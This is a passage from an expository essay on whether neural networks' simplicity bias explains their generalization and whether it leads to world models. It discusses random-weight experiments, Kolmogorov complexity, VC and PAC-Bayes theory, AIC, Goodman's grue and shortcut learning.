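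Larger starting weights might also have harmed training in some way unrelated to simplicity. To address this, Mingard and colleagues tried to predict the results from random draws alone, using Bayes's theorem. The prior P(*f*) is how often random weights produce the function *f*, and the likelihood is 1 if *f* fits every training label and 0 otherwise. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits *m* randomly chosen examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^*m*. With 64 examples, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits them all about 0.1% of the time, and one that is wrong on half of inputs does so about once in 2 × 10¹⁹ times.

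They then grouped functions by complexity and multiplied the prior probability of each level by the average survival chance of the five most accurate functions they had found at that level. This predicted how complex the functions learned by real training would be. The predictions closely matched the trained networks for both strengths of bias and for several targets and training-set sizes. So most of the difference between the two networks probably comes from the random draws rather than from a separate effect on training.

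The prior also sets an approximate limit on test error. If random weights fit the training set *S* with probability P(*S*), the expected error is at most about ln(1/P(*S*))/*m*. If one draw in a million fits 64 labels, for example, the limit is about 22%. For the random learner, P(*S*) is 2⁻⁶⁴, which gives a useless limit of 69%.

The evidence from real images is less direct. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Networks whose starting weights varied more widely again learned more complex functions and made more test errors, and the advantage of the simpler networks shrank when a quarter or half of the training labels were wrong. These networks were too large for the Bayesian calculation, so the argument that the same explanation applies to them rests on their similar results. The experimenters also could not make the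 bias much stronger than it is in ordinary networks, so they could not test whether a stronger preference for simplicity would help.

### What counts as a simple function

Everything so far depends on how complexity is measured. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that common functions were also simple by two other kinds of measure: the size of the smallest logical formula that expresses the function, and sensitivity, which is how readily the output changes when an input changes. For images, both groups used the critical sample ratio, an estimate of how densely the boundaries between different labels are packed around the data.

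These measures agree on many functions but not all. The parity function outputs 1 whenever an odd number of its inputs are 1. A one-line program can compute it, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low. But flipping any single input flips the output, so it is as complex as a function can be when measured by sensitivity. A network that avoids sensitive functions would therefore avoid some functions that very short programs can compute. Valle Pérez and colleagues say it is an open question which measure best captures the regularities of the real world.

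### Whether real data are simple in the same way

The razor suits the world only if real data are simple by a measure that networks share. Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data are simple in this way, and they tested this by using trained networks to compress labels. If two people have the same CIFAR-10 images but only one has the labels, sending each label directly takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If both also have a network that gives the correct label a probability of 90%, a suitable code can send that label in about 0.15 bits. In their test, the total was far smaller than the number of bits needed to send the labels directly, even after adding the compressed size of the network and of the decoding program. Random labels would almost never compress this much.

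The more striking experiment used convolutional networks on data they were not designed for. These networks detect local patterns that can appear anywhere in a picture. Goldblum and colleagues converted each row of data tables on subjects such as airline delays and ad clicks into a small image, with one pixel per column. Neighboring pixels in these images have no particular relation to each other. The networks still predicted well, and bounds based on their compressed size accounted for most of their accuracy.

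Language models show a similar bias. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas built from 2, the position *i*, addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For instance, (2 + *i*) × *i* gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 assigned exponentially lower probability to sequences that needed longer formulas, and the bias toward simple sequences was stronger in larger versions. GPT-3 might have learned this bias from its training text, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested copies of the earlier model GPT-2 with random weights. These untrained models produced repetitive strings of two symbols, such as 0000000000 or 0101010101, far more often than chance would.

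Repetition is a narrow kind of simplicity, however. A model's tendency to repeat itself helps on many sequences, but it is weak evidence that the model favors the short formulas in which physicists write laws. Goldblum and colleagues also accept that a transformer, the design behind most language models, does only a limited amount of computing for each input. It therefore cannot carry out many algorithms that have short descriptions and would generalize well.

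*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) uses the same two premises to explain why very large networks do not overfit. Wilson recommends combining a model that can fit almost anything with a "soft inductive bias", a preference for simple solutions that rules nothing out. Wilson's main example is a curve of the form *w*₀ + *w*₁*x* + *w*₂*x*² + …, with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with its power of *x*. If the data lie on a line, the penalty drives the higher coefficients toward zero. If the data are more complicated, the model uses as many powers as the data require. In Wilson's tests on three problems, a 15th-order curve with this penalty did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalized 15th-order curve, regardless of the number of data points. A 150th-order version could fit pure noise perfectly and still describe structured data well, much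 as the networks in the random-label experiment did.

The preference also helps when people know only part of the structure in advance. Wilson describes experiments on molecules, whose properties do not change when the molecule rotates. Networks with a soft preference for this symmetry did about as well as networks constrained to have it, and they learned it almost perfectly from very little data. When the data was only approximately symmetric, the soft preference did much better than the strict constraint.

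These results make it plausible that one general preference suits many kinds of data. But the datasets are not a random sample of the world's problems. People mostly collect labels and publish benchmarks when they expect the labels to be predictable, and datasets on which every learner fails tend to get little attention. More fundamentally, *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) asks what the complexity is relative to, and points out that success on past problems cannot by itself justify expecting success on new ones. Predicting the next problem from earlier ones is also a learning task, so the no-free-lunch theorem applies to it too.

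Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring simplicity relative to the information a learner already has. By this measure, a short command that downloads existing software is simple, however long the software is. They prove that an ideal learner with a preference for this kind of simplicity does almost as well as any rival, unless the rival's code contains extra information about the data. No computer can run this learner, and they regard the evidence that real networks resemble it as preliminary. They also don't prove that the ideal learner will predict well, only that no realistic alternative will do much better. Whether the preference leads to good predictions in the real world remains an empirical question, and the cross-domain experiments are the best evidence so far.

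### Two theoretical results from 2026

Most training includes weight decay, which repeatedly shrinks the weights. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a connection between small weights and short programs. The norm is a measure of the total size of the weights. If every weight is a multiple of some smallest step δ, the least norm that lets a network compute a function *f* satisfies

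‖θ‖*ₚᵖ* / δ*ᵖ* ~ *K*(*f*) / log₂ *K*(*f*)

The left side equals the number of nonzero weights if each has size δ. The ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as functions become more complex.

The proof works in both directions. Listing the positions of a network's *N* nonzero weights is enough to describe it and takes about log₂ *N* bits per weight, so a network with a small norm always has a short description. Conversely, the positions of the nonzero weights can store a program, and the rest of the network can run it.

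The theorem applies to looped networks, which run the same layers repeatedly with as much memory as they need, and so can compute anything a computer can. It concerns only the smallest possible norm and does not show that training finds it. The formula also holds only in the limit of long programs, and a program of a million bits is still far from that limit. The formula gives about 50,000 nonzero weights for such a program, but the construction in the proof uses about 375,000 to store it. Musat also tried to extend the result from the smallest network to randomly drawn ones, with partly negative results. As looped networks with independent random weights grow larger, either almost none of them have a small norm or almost all of them never produce any output. So the theorem supports a simplicity bias from weight decay, but not the bias that Louis's group found in random weights.

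The second result concerns the depth of layered machines in which every node computes a randomly chosen logical function of all the nodes in the layer below. Fink (2026) studies these in *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*. With two inputs and one intermediate layer, there are 4,096 ways to choose the functions but only 16 possible results. "Always true" has a probability of 17% and "true if either input is true" has 5%, whereas each would have 6% if all results were equally likely. As depth increases, the simplest functions become exponentially more likely relative to the others, which Fink describes as a move toward algorithmic probability, the kind of weighting used in Solomonoff's prior. But Fink (2026), in *Exact distribution of the output of a deep-layered machine*, shows that the bias peaks at a depth proportional to 2^*k* for *k* inputs. Beyond that depth, the machine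 almost always computes "always true" or "always false".

A function counts as simple in Fink's theory if its outputs are nearly all 1 or nearly all 0. The function that copies its first input and ignores the rest is extremely simple by most standards, including program length, but half of its outputs are 1, so it has exactly the same probability as any patternless function with the same number of 1s. With seven inputs, Fink's approximate formula makes it about nine times *less* likely at the peak than if every function were equally likely. Fink proves that stacking layers can produce a strong bias, but the bias is toward lopsided functions and gives little reason to expect structured ones.

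### Whether training behaves like random drawing

The experiments with random weights apply to trained networks only if gradient descent finds roughly the same functions as drawing weights at random until they fit the data. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that gradient descent samples almost uniformly from the weights that fit the data. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), from the same group, tested this assumption by comparing how often stochastic gradient descent reached particular functions with how often random drawing would. The two sets of probabilities correlated closely for several standard networks and datasets. The paper concludes that the training algorithm is not the main source of the bias, although it has smaller effects of its own.

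The related volume hypothesis holds that solutions that generalize well take up much more of the space of possible weights than others, so almost any search will find them. In support of it, Wilson cites work by Chiang and colleagues, who drew weights at random until a network fit its training data and found that it could generalize about as well as a trained one. But *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) points out that those tasks were very simple.

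Later work found that whether random drawing generalizes as well as gradient descent depends on the network and the amount of data. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that random drawing generalizes worse as networks get wider and better as they get deeper, and that gradient descent generalizes better in at least one case. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that earlier experiments with conflicting results used very different amounts of data. They estimated how many weight settings of simplified, binary networks reach each combination of training and test accuracy. Across several designs and datasets, the advantage of gradient descent over random drawing generally shrank as the training set grew.

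Liu and colleagues found that a network that first memorized random labels went on to generalize much worse, which also counts against the assumption of uniform sampling. If training sampled all the fitting weights evenly, its starting point would not matter. A network's design probably supplies much of its simplicity bias when training starts from ordinary random weights, and gradient descent probably adds to it, especially in wide networks with little data. The first step in the argument, that networks favor simple functions, is therefore fairly secure, but nobody has measured the bias of a large modern network as exactly as that of the network with seven inputs.

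### From accurate predictions to internal structure

This case is about accurate prediction. The parameter-function map describes a network only by its outputs, so a function's probability is the total probability of all the ways of computing it, including ways that resemble a lookup table and ways that use the variables behind the data.

The bias does not always pick the right function. In experiments by Mingard and colleagues, the strongly biased network predicted better than its rivals, but the function it learned was usually simpler than the target.

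Some of the evidence concerns structure. Wilson reports that vision transformers, which are not built to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in a picture, can learn to do so more consistently than convolutional networks that have this rule built in. A transformer that does this has learned a real regularity of the visual world. But this result describes how the network's outputs depend on its inputs, and doesn't show that the network represents objects or their positions.

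A world model would also need a bias toward simple ways of computing a function. Musat's theorem comes closer to this bias because the norm belongs to a particular set of weights, and a wasteful computation would raise it. The simplest computation would also have to use the true variables, and whether it does depends on the data. For the path of a single planet, a formula for an ellipse may well be shorter than a program that calculates gravitational forces and adds up their effects. The program becomes the shorter description only when the same law has to cover many different orbits.

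## The case that simplicity buys prediction at most

Many philosophers and statisticians accept that a preference for simplicity helps people predict but deny that simplicity is a sign of truth. If they are right, a simplicity bias could explain why a network is accurate on new data without giving any reason to expect a true world model inside it. Some critics also argue that nobody has yet explained why the bias should help networks predict at all.

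### Simplicity as a reason for use

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that science aims at empirically adequate theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* explains that a theory is empirically adequate, roughly, if everything it implies about observable things and events is true. Someone can accept such a theory while remaining undecided about whether the electrons or fields it mentions exist. Van Fraassen counted simplicity among the pragmatic virtues, which are reasons to use a theory but not to believe it.

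A network that correctly predicted every planet's position would be adequate in this sense, whatever variables it used internally. The comparison with electrons is imperfect, though, because people can often observe things that are missing from a network's input. A network trained on lists of moves never receives the board, but researchers can compare the board with a probe's output. They can therefore find a world model despite van Fraassen's doubts about unobservable things, but those doubts suggest that they should look for one directly instead of inferring it from the simplicity of the network's function.

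*Simplicity is not truth-indicative* offers one reason why simplicity might seem to be a sign of truth even if it is not. People tend to add complications to a failing theory instead of rethinking it, so a complicated theory is often one that has already failed several times. The reason to distrust it would then be those failures rather than its complexity.

### Akaike's criterion

Beyond being convenient, simplicity can improve prediction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* distinguishes theories that posit fewer entities from those with fewer adjustable parameters, and the clearest results concern parameters. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike published one of these results in 1973, and Forster and Sober (1994) brought it to philosophers' attention in *How to Tell When Simpler … Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions*.

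Suppose that a family of curves has *k* adjustable parameters, and that its best-fitting member gives the data a probability of *L*. Under fairly general conditions, and with enough data, an unbiased estimate of how well that curve will predict new data from the same source is

ln *L* − *k*

Statisticians usually multiply this by −2 and call the result the Akaike information criterion, or AIC. The penalty is one unit per parameter because, on average, fitting each parameter to noise makes the curve look half a unit better on the old data than it should and makes it half a unit worse on new data.

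Suppose, for example, that an object moves along a very slightly curved path, a parabola. Each measurement of its height has a random error with a standard deviation of σ = 10 mm. The best possible straight line departs from the true path by only *b* = 1 mm (as a root-mean-square average). If someone fits a curve with *k* parameters to *n* measurements, its expected squared error on new measurements at the same places is

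σ²(1 + *k*/*n*) + *b*²

A line has two parameters. A parabola has three, but its *b* is zero because it has the right form.

| Measurements | Expected squared error, line (mm²) | Expected squared error, parabola (mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 109 | 112 |
| 100 | 103 | 103 |
| 400 | 101.5 | 100.75 |

With 25 measurements, the line predicts better even though it has the wrong form, because estimating the curvature from so few data adds more error than leaving it out. AIC switches to the parabola at the right point on average. Adding curvature improves ln *L* by an average of ½ + *nb*²/2σ², which exceeds AIC's penalty of one unit once there are more than 100 measurements. A learner that aims only at prediction should therefore ignore real but weak features of the world when data are scarce. The same reasoning applies to a network that could represent a weak hidden variable or leave it out.

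AIC does not reliably find the true family even with unlimited data. If the path is really straight, noise alone will improve the parabola's ln *L* by more than one unit about 16% of the time, however many measurements there are, and AIC will then pick the parabola. The Bayesian information criterion subtracts (*k*/2) ln *n* from ln *L* instead of *k*. With enough data, it almost always picks the true family if that family is among the candidates. In the example, however, it would on average keep the line until there were about 530 measurements, although the parabola predicts better after 100. A preference for simplicity can therefore help people find the true family when it is among the candidates, but the best strength of preference for finding it differs from the best strength for prediction.

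### Why simple classes generalize

Counting parameters works for polynomials but not for every learner. Statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical framework for machine learning, uses a more general measure. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2024) draws on this theory to defend a preference for simplicity without assuming that the world is simple.

The theory assumes that training examples and new examples come independently from the same unknown source. A function's true risk is the probability that it mislabels a new example, and its empirical error is the fraction of training examples it mislabels. The difference between them is the generalization gap.

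For a single function chosen in advance and tested on 5,000 examples, the chance that the gap exceeds five percentage points is at most 2*e*⁻²⁵, or about 3 in 100 billion. But a learner chooses its function after seeing the data, and with enough candidates, one of them will fit by luck. The theory therefore requires uniform convergence: the gap is probably small for *every* candidate at once. With a billion candidates, the chance that any of them has a gap above five points is at most a billion times larger, which is still under 3%.

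Most classes contain infinitely many functions, so the theory measures their capacity by the labelings they can produce. A class shatters a set of points if it contains a function for every way of labeling them with 0s and 1s. The size of the largest set it can shatter is its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. For example, the functions that divide a page with a straight line can label three points in all eight ways, unless the points lie on one line. They can't do this for any set of four points. If the points are the corners of a square, for instance, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. The VC dimension of this class is therefore 3, whereas the class of all polynomial curves has an infinite VC dimension.

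The fundamental theorem of the field is that a class has uniform convergence if and only if its VC dimension is finite. If the dimension is *d* and there are *m* examples, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every function in the class has a gap of at most

*C* √((*d* + ln(1/δ)) / *m*)

where *C* is a constant. People who want this guarantee must choose a class with a low capacity, and the lower the capacity, the stronger the guarantee.

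The theorem holds for every possible source of data, so this argument does not require the world to be simple. If the world is too complicated for the chosen class, every function in the class will have a high true risk, but the empirical error will probably be high too, so people will notice the failure. For the same reason, the argument does not show that a learner will find the truth. The theorem ensures that the learner probably finds nearly the best function in its class, but even the best one may be badly wrong.

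A class small enough for the guarantee is often too small to contain a good function. Sterkenburg therefore wrote a sequel about regularization, also called *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (2026). In the version he defends, people arrange many classes in order before seeing the data, and the learner minimizes the sum of the empirical error and a penalty that grows with the capacity of the class. This preference for smaller classes can improve the guarantee a lot if one of them happens to contain the best function, and weakens it only slightly otherwise. For example, with 100 nested classes whose VC dimensions run from 1 to 100, the guaranteed limit on the error is about 44% lower than when searching the largest class without a penalty if the best function first appears in the 25th class, and about 2% higher if it first appears in the last.

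The philosopher John Norton objects that any preference for simplicity stands in for facts about the subject being studied. A comparison by Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues (2022) might seem to support this, since a penalty for complexity improved their guarantees if the truth was in a simple class and weakened them if it was in a complex one. Sterkenburg accepts that the order of the classes suits some domains better than others, but replies that a method is a strategy, which can be clever without being true. This is a convincing defense of the method, but it also supports the view that simplicity is not evidence of truth, because a strategy that makes sense whether or not the world is simple cannot show that the world is simple.

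According to Sterkenburg, Kelly rejects the framework because it covers only "passive prediction", whereas people act on their beliefs and can change the source of the data by doing so. If the source changes, the guarantee no longer applies. Predicting the effects of an action often requires knowing what causes what, so a learner that is accurate only under unchanged conditions may lack the causal knowledge that a world model would supply.

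### From classes to single functions

The classical theorems don't explain the success of large networks, which have enough capacity to fit random labels. For example, suppose that 10% of all labels are wrong at random, in both the training data and new data. Even the best possible function will then disagree with 10% of the new labels. A network that fits every training label has zero training error, so the gap between its training error and its error on new data is at least ten percentage points, however much data it receives. No theorem in which this gap shrinks to zero as the data grow can apply to such a network.

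Researchers have responded by appealing to the simplicity of the particular function a network learns. The computer scientist Mikhail Belkin recommends the smoothest function that fits the data perfectly and calls this "a very pure form of Occam's razor". Wilson and Mingard's group appeal to low Kolmogorov complexity instead. Some writers treat the step from simplicity to good predictions as obvious. For example, the forum post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* describes low-complexity functions as more likely to generalize "as per Occam's Razor".

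Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this step lacks support:

1. The classical theorems connect the capacity of a *class* of functions to the generalization gap.
2. Interpolating networks have a very high capacity and do not give up any fit for simplicity, so these theorems cannot explain their success.
3. The new accounts therefore appeal to a preference for simple *individual* functions within a very large class.
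4. No comparable theorem connects the simplicity of an individual function to its performance on new data.
5. The new accounts must therefore assume that simple functions are better, and calling this Occam's razor makes the assumption look like an established principle.

The fourth premise is the most contentious, because classical results can appear to be about simple functions. The guarantee applies to functions with short descriptions because there are few of them, fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ with descriptions of up to *n* bits. Judea Pearl pointed out in 1978 that any other class of the same size would do equally well, and that the simplicity of the functions is "only incidental".

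Herrmann, one of the three authors, had used this point in 2020 against a 1987 result by Blumer and colleagues, who proved that what they called Occam algorithms learn reliably. An Occam algorithm finds a hypothesis that fits *m* examples and takes at most ℓ^*c* *m*^α bits to describe, where ℓ is the length of the true hypothesis and *c* is at least 1. The exponent α is less than 1, so the limit grows more slowly than the number of examples, and with enough examples the hypothesis cannot simply store the labels.

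Herrmann replied that the proof depends only on the number of candidates. Suppose there are 2⁵⁰ candidates and 1,000 noiseless examples. The chance that at least one candidate with an error above 5% fits every example is less than one in ten million. This bound holds whether the candidates are the simplest hypotheses or the most complex ones, which Herrmann's "Anti-Occam" algorithm would use.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) defend the original result in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*. Louis also worked on the experiments that drew network weights at random. The two object that there may be no most complex hypotheses, because a hypothesis can have infinitely many descriptions of ever greater length. More importantly, they argue that a short list is useful only if it contains the true hypothesis or something close to it. An Occam algorithm can start with the shortest descriptions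 and add longer ones until it reaches the truth, whereas an arbitrary list may never include it.

That is a good practical reason to search in order of length. But the same reason supports any ordering that has a starting point and eventually includes every hypothesis, and searching by description length is faster than the alternatives only if the truth has a short description. Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept that Occam algorithms provide no evidence for simpler hypotheses. They also suggest that Blumer and colleagues never meant their remarks about Occam's razor as serious philosophy. Keinath-Esmail and Louis think the important question is why the data people care about are so simple.

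### Grue, sine curves and the choice of language

A theorem about the simplicity of individual functions would also need a fixed way to measure simplicity. Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the word "grue", from the 1950s, shows why this is difficult. Something is grue if it is green and is examined before some future time *t*, or if it is blue and is not examined before *t*. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they disagree about emeralds first examined after *t*.

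The definition of "grue" mentions a time, but this doesn't show that "green" is simpler, because which definition mentions a time depends on the words a speaker starts with. People who grew up with "grue" and a matching word "bleen", which means blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise, would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, and bleen otherwise".

The same thing happens with curves. The length of a pendulum is proportional to the square of the time it takes to swing, so the graph is a parabola if we plot length against time but a straight line if we plot it against time squared. Changing the variables in this way can change both the number of parameters needed to describe a single function and the bumpiness of its graph.

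Counting parameters can also badly misjudge the complexity of a whole class of functions. The functions sin(α*x*) have one adjustable number, α, and each becomes a classifier if we label a point positive where the curve is above zero and negative where it is below. This class can fit any labels on the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. To choose α, we multiply π by a whole number that encodes the labels. The number ends in 1, has a 1 in the tens place if the first point should be negative, a 1 in the hundreds place if the second should be, and so on, with 0s elsewhere. For example, to label the first three points positive, negative and positive, we set α to 101π. The curve's values at those points are then sin(10.1π), sin(1.01π) and sin(0.101π), which have the required signs. The whole number can encode as many labels as we like in its digits, so the class has infinite VC dimension.

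Capacity avoids this problem because it depends only on the labelings a class can produce, not on how people describe its members. Sterkenburg and colleagues see this as the achievement of the classical theory and think the new accounts lose it by returning to individual functions.

Defenders of Kolmogorov complexity can appeal to the invariance theorem. If *K_A*(*x*) is the length of the shortest program for *x* in language *A*, and *K_B*(*x*) is its length in language *B*, then

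*K_A*(*x*) ≤ *K_B*(*x*) + *c*

The constant *c* is the length of a program in *A* that can run programs written in *B*, and it does not depend on *x*. Complexity measured in the two languages therefore differs by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for very long strings.

For finite data, the constant can matter a great deal. Each function computed by the seven-input network is a string of only 128 bits. If the constant were 1,000 bits, two languages could rank these functions in completely different orders and still satisfy the theorem. The constant matters less for the labels of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Listing them takes about 166,000 bits, so a constant of 1,000 bits would barely affect whether they compress. But the theorem puts no limit on how large the constant can be, because for any function we can design a language that gives that function a one-bit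 name.

In practice, nobody writes programs in such contrived languages, and random labels would probably be more complex than real ones in ordinary programming languages. This makes the worry less serious for large datasets. But people developed these languages while dealing with this world, so a function that is short in them may succeed because of knowledge already built into the language. Sterkenburg and colleagues therefore treat the choice of language as part of the inductive bias. The corresponding choice for a network is its design, which makes some functions easy to express and others hard.

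The choice of language can even determine whether learning is feasible. Keinath-Esmail and Louis describe a type of logical formula that, according to a widely held conjecture, no efficient algorithm can learn if it must write its hypotheses in the same form. An efficient algorithm can learn these formulas if it writes its hypotheses in another form. They conclude that the dependence on language is a fact about the theory of learning, not a flaw in it. This seems right, but it means that the success of a simple hypothesis always partly reflects a good choice of language.

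### Compression bounds

The best reply to the fourth premise comes from a family of theorems called PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). Lotfi and colleagues (2022) used them to derive informative limits on the error of real networks from how far the networks compress. A simple bound of this kind applies to any function *h* that takes *K* bits to describe in a code fixed before anyone sees the data. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

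true risk of *h* ≤ empirical error of *h* + √((*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*m*)

For instance, if a network fits all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training labels and compresses to 10,000 bits, its true risk is at most about 26% (with δ = 5%). A network that fits random labels will almost always need about 166,000 bits or more, which makes the bound useless because it exceeds 100%. Unlike the classical theorems, the formula can give different bounds for two functions that the same network could learn. If both fit the training data equally well, the one with the shorter description gets the tighter bound.

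Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that these bounds depend on the choice of code, which amounts to a prior because a function with a *K*-bit description gets a weight of 2^−*K*, as in Solomonoff's method. The theorem is equally valid for a code that gives short descriptions to bizarre functions, but the bound is tight only if the functions that fit the data happen to have short descriptions in the chosen code. Lotfi and colleagues say they do because real datasets have a "tremendous amount of structure". This is an assumption about the data, and the new accounts were supposed to justify it.

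The answer is only partly convincing. Once a network fits the data and compresses well, the guarantee holds for any source of data, including a complicated one. Nobody has to assume the data have structure, because the compression has already revealed it. These bounds therefore connect a property of an individual function to its accuracy. But the critics are right that this property is a short name in a code chosen beforehand, which need not be simplicity in any ordinary sense. The theorem also gives no reason to expect the next dataset to compress. And it limits only the error on new examples from the same source, so a compressed network with a low error bound could still represent the wrong variables.

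More recent theory has a similar limitation. *Self-Regularized Learning Methods* (Schölpple, Liu and Steinwart, 2026) studies algorithms whose learned function is never much more complex than the simplest function with the same training error. Its framework covers both explicit regularization and gradient descent, and could help explain how training keeps complexity down without an explicit penalty. But keeping complexity down helps only when some simple function fits the data.

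### Where the missing link might come from

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several explanations of why a bias toward simple functions is good. The most direct is that the world is simple, taken either as a basic principle like Chen's or as a claim about nature. They find such a general metaphysical assumption hard to believe. They also point out that treating machine learning's success as evidence for a simple world is the reverse of using a simple world to explain that success.

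That second complaint is weaker than it looks, because a hypothesis can explain the same evidence that supports it. Tracks in the snow are evidence that a fox passed by, and the fox also explains the tracks. A more serious problem is that simple laws can produce data that look very complicated. A short program with a short key can encrypt a text so well that no practical learner finds any pattern in the result. The parity function is a smaller example, since it is short to program but highly sensitive to changes in its input. So even if the laws of physics are simple, the labels on photographs may not be simple in the sense that suits a network. The hypothesis would have to be that the world produces data that are simple *for networks*, which comes close to restating the success it was meant to explain.

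Alternatively, people may make the data simple. Researchers choose the categories, standardize the measurements and discard cases that do not fit, so their datasets may contain simple patterns that a network can find. CIFAR-10 fits this description well. Its designers chose ten familiar classes, and the random-label experiment shows that changing only the labels removes the pattern linking them to the images.

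If this were the whole explanation, networks should do worse on data that people have organized less. Language models are a problem for this explanation because they learn from enormous amounts of internet text that nobody arranged for the purpose. Sterkenburg and colleagues acknowledge this and allow that the world may supply some of the patterns people collect. The explanation is therefore plausible for labeled benchmarks but incomplete. Where it is correct, it also weakens the link between simplicity and truth, since a network that finds the simple pattern in such a dataset may have learned how the dataset's makers sort things instead of how the things themselves differ.

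The remaining option is to give up the general claim and ask which biases suit which kinds of data. Batterman and Woodward do this for photographs. They think deep networks are well suited to exploiting the statistical structure of these images. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe this as a retreat, because it replaces one principle of learning with many local assumptions, and in some domains the useful bias may not be toward simplicity. But researchers can check local assumptions against the data, which they cannot do with the claim that the world as a whole is simple.

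## The case that the bias selects shortcuts or fits only some domains

Most photographs of ducks and gulls show water behind the bird, unlike most photographs of sparrows. A network trained to separate waterbirds from land birds can therefore do well by detecting water, which is easier than recognizing birds. This shortcut fails for a duck on a lawn. Some researchers think a simplicity bias makes such mistakes likely, because the simplest feature that works is often not the one that makes the label correct. Others think the bias suits only some kinds of data, so no general verdict on it is possible.

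### Features that networks ignore

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tests how strongly networks prefer simple features, using datasets in which many features could each predict the label perfectly. In one dataset, each example was a list of 50 numbers belonging to one of two classes. The first number was positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut at zero separates them. Each of the other 49 numbers fell into one of five bands that alternated between the classes, so separating the classes using any one of them takes four cuts. A feature that needs fewer cuts counts as simpler.

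After training, the experimenters shuffled the values of some features among the test examples. This breaks the link between those features and the label, so a network that relies on them scores lower. The scores below are for networks with 2,000 hidden units. A score of 1.00 means the network separated the classes perfectly, and 0.50 is chance.

| Simplest feature | Other features | Score, simplest feature shuffled | Score, all others shuffled |
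|---|---|---|---|
| One cut | 49 with five bands | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| One cut | 249 with five bands | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Five bands | 49 with seven bands | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Five bands | 249 with seven bands | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The networks used only the simplest feature, even when 249 others were available. They ignored five-band features in the first two datasets but used them when the alternatives had seven bands. The networks could have learned the complex features, because they still reached 100% accuracy when the experimenters removed the simplest feature and kept the number of examples the same. Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for networks with one hidden layer. When one simple feature and one three-band feature both predict the label, gradient descent puts a large weight on the simple feature and leaves the weight on the other close to its random starting value.

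Image networks also ignored a useful feature. Each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle, with zeros always paired with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard networks reached 100% accuracy, and shuffling the vehicles did not lower their accuracy. Yet one of the same architectures reached 95.4% when trained with only the vehicles as a cue.

Both halves of these images always match the label, so neither is the "true" feature. The result matters for world models because a network can predict perfectly without using half the variables that produced its data.

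In another experiment, the preference also reduced accuracy. The simplest feature was uninformative for one example in ten, so a network that relied on it could be right at most 95% of the time, while each of the seven-band features still predicted every label correctly. Networks of six sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples. Shuffling the simplest feature reduced their accuracy to chance, while shuffling the seven-band features barely changed it. A search over learning rates and other training settings did not help. On the other datasets, networks still did not use the complex features when the experimenters averaged several networks or trained them to resist deliberately misleading inputs.

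These datasets are artificial, and the idea that shortcuts in ordinary data are simple in the same sense is only a hypothesis. But the experiments show that when several features are predictive, the one a network relies on most can be the least accurate.

### How the amount of data changes the choice

A network's preference for a shortcut may not last as its dataset grows. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a problem of compression. As when Goldblum's group compressed the CIFAR-10 labels, a sender transmits a model and then uses its predictions to transmit the labels of *N* examples in fewer bits. Leaving out a part that is the same for every model, the expected cost in bits is

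total cost = *L* + *N* × *D*

Here *L* is the description length of the model in bits, and *D* is the average number of extra bits per label that the sender needs because the model's probabilities differ from the true ones. The sender transmits the *L* bits once and an average of *D* extra bits for every example. A short model therefore gives the smallest total when the dataset is small, even if it predicts badly, but once the dataset is large enough, an accurate model gives a smaller total even if it is long.

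An example with invented numbers shows what follows. Suppose that three models can label the bird photographs:

- The shortcut model detects water. It takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per label.
- The causal model uses the bird's body. It takes 1,100 bits and wastes 0.1 bits per label.
- The environment-specific model also works out from the vegetation which nature reserve the photograph comes from, and adjusts its guess to the birds that live there. It takes 5,100 bits and wastes 0.05 bits per label.

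| Examples | Shortcut | Causal | Environment-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **600** | 1,200 | 5,150 |
| 10,000 | 5,100 | **2,100** | 5,600 |
| 100,000 | 50,100 | 11,100 | **10,100** |

The shortcut model has the smallest total for 1,000 examples, the causal model for 10,000 and the environment-specific model for 100,000. The shortcut and causal models have equal totals at 2,500 examples, where 100 + 0.5*N* = 1,100 + 0.1*N*. The causal and environment-specific models have equal totals at 80,000, where 1,100 + 0.1*N* = 5,100 + 0.05*N*. A network that always used the model with the smallest total would get better at labeling birds in unfamiliar places once it had more than 2,500 examples, and could get worse again after 80,000. Marty and colleagues point out that limiting the training data could therefore sometimes make a network more reliable.

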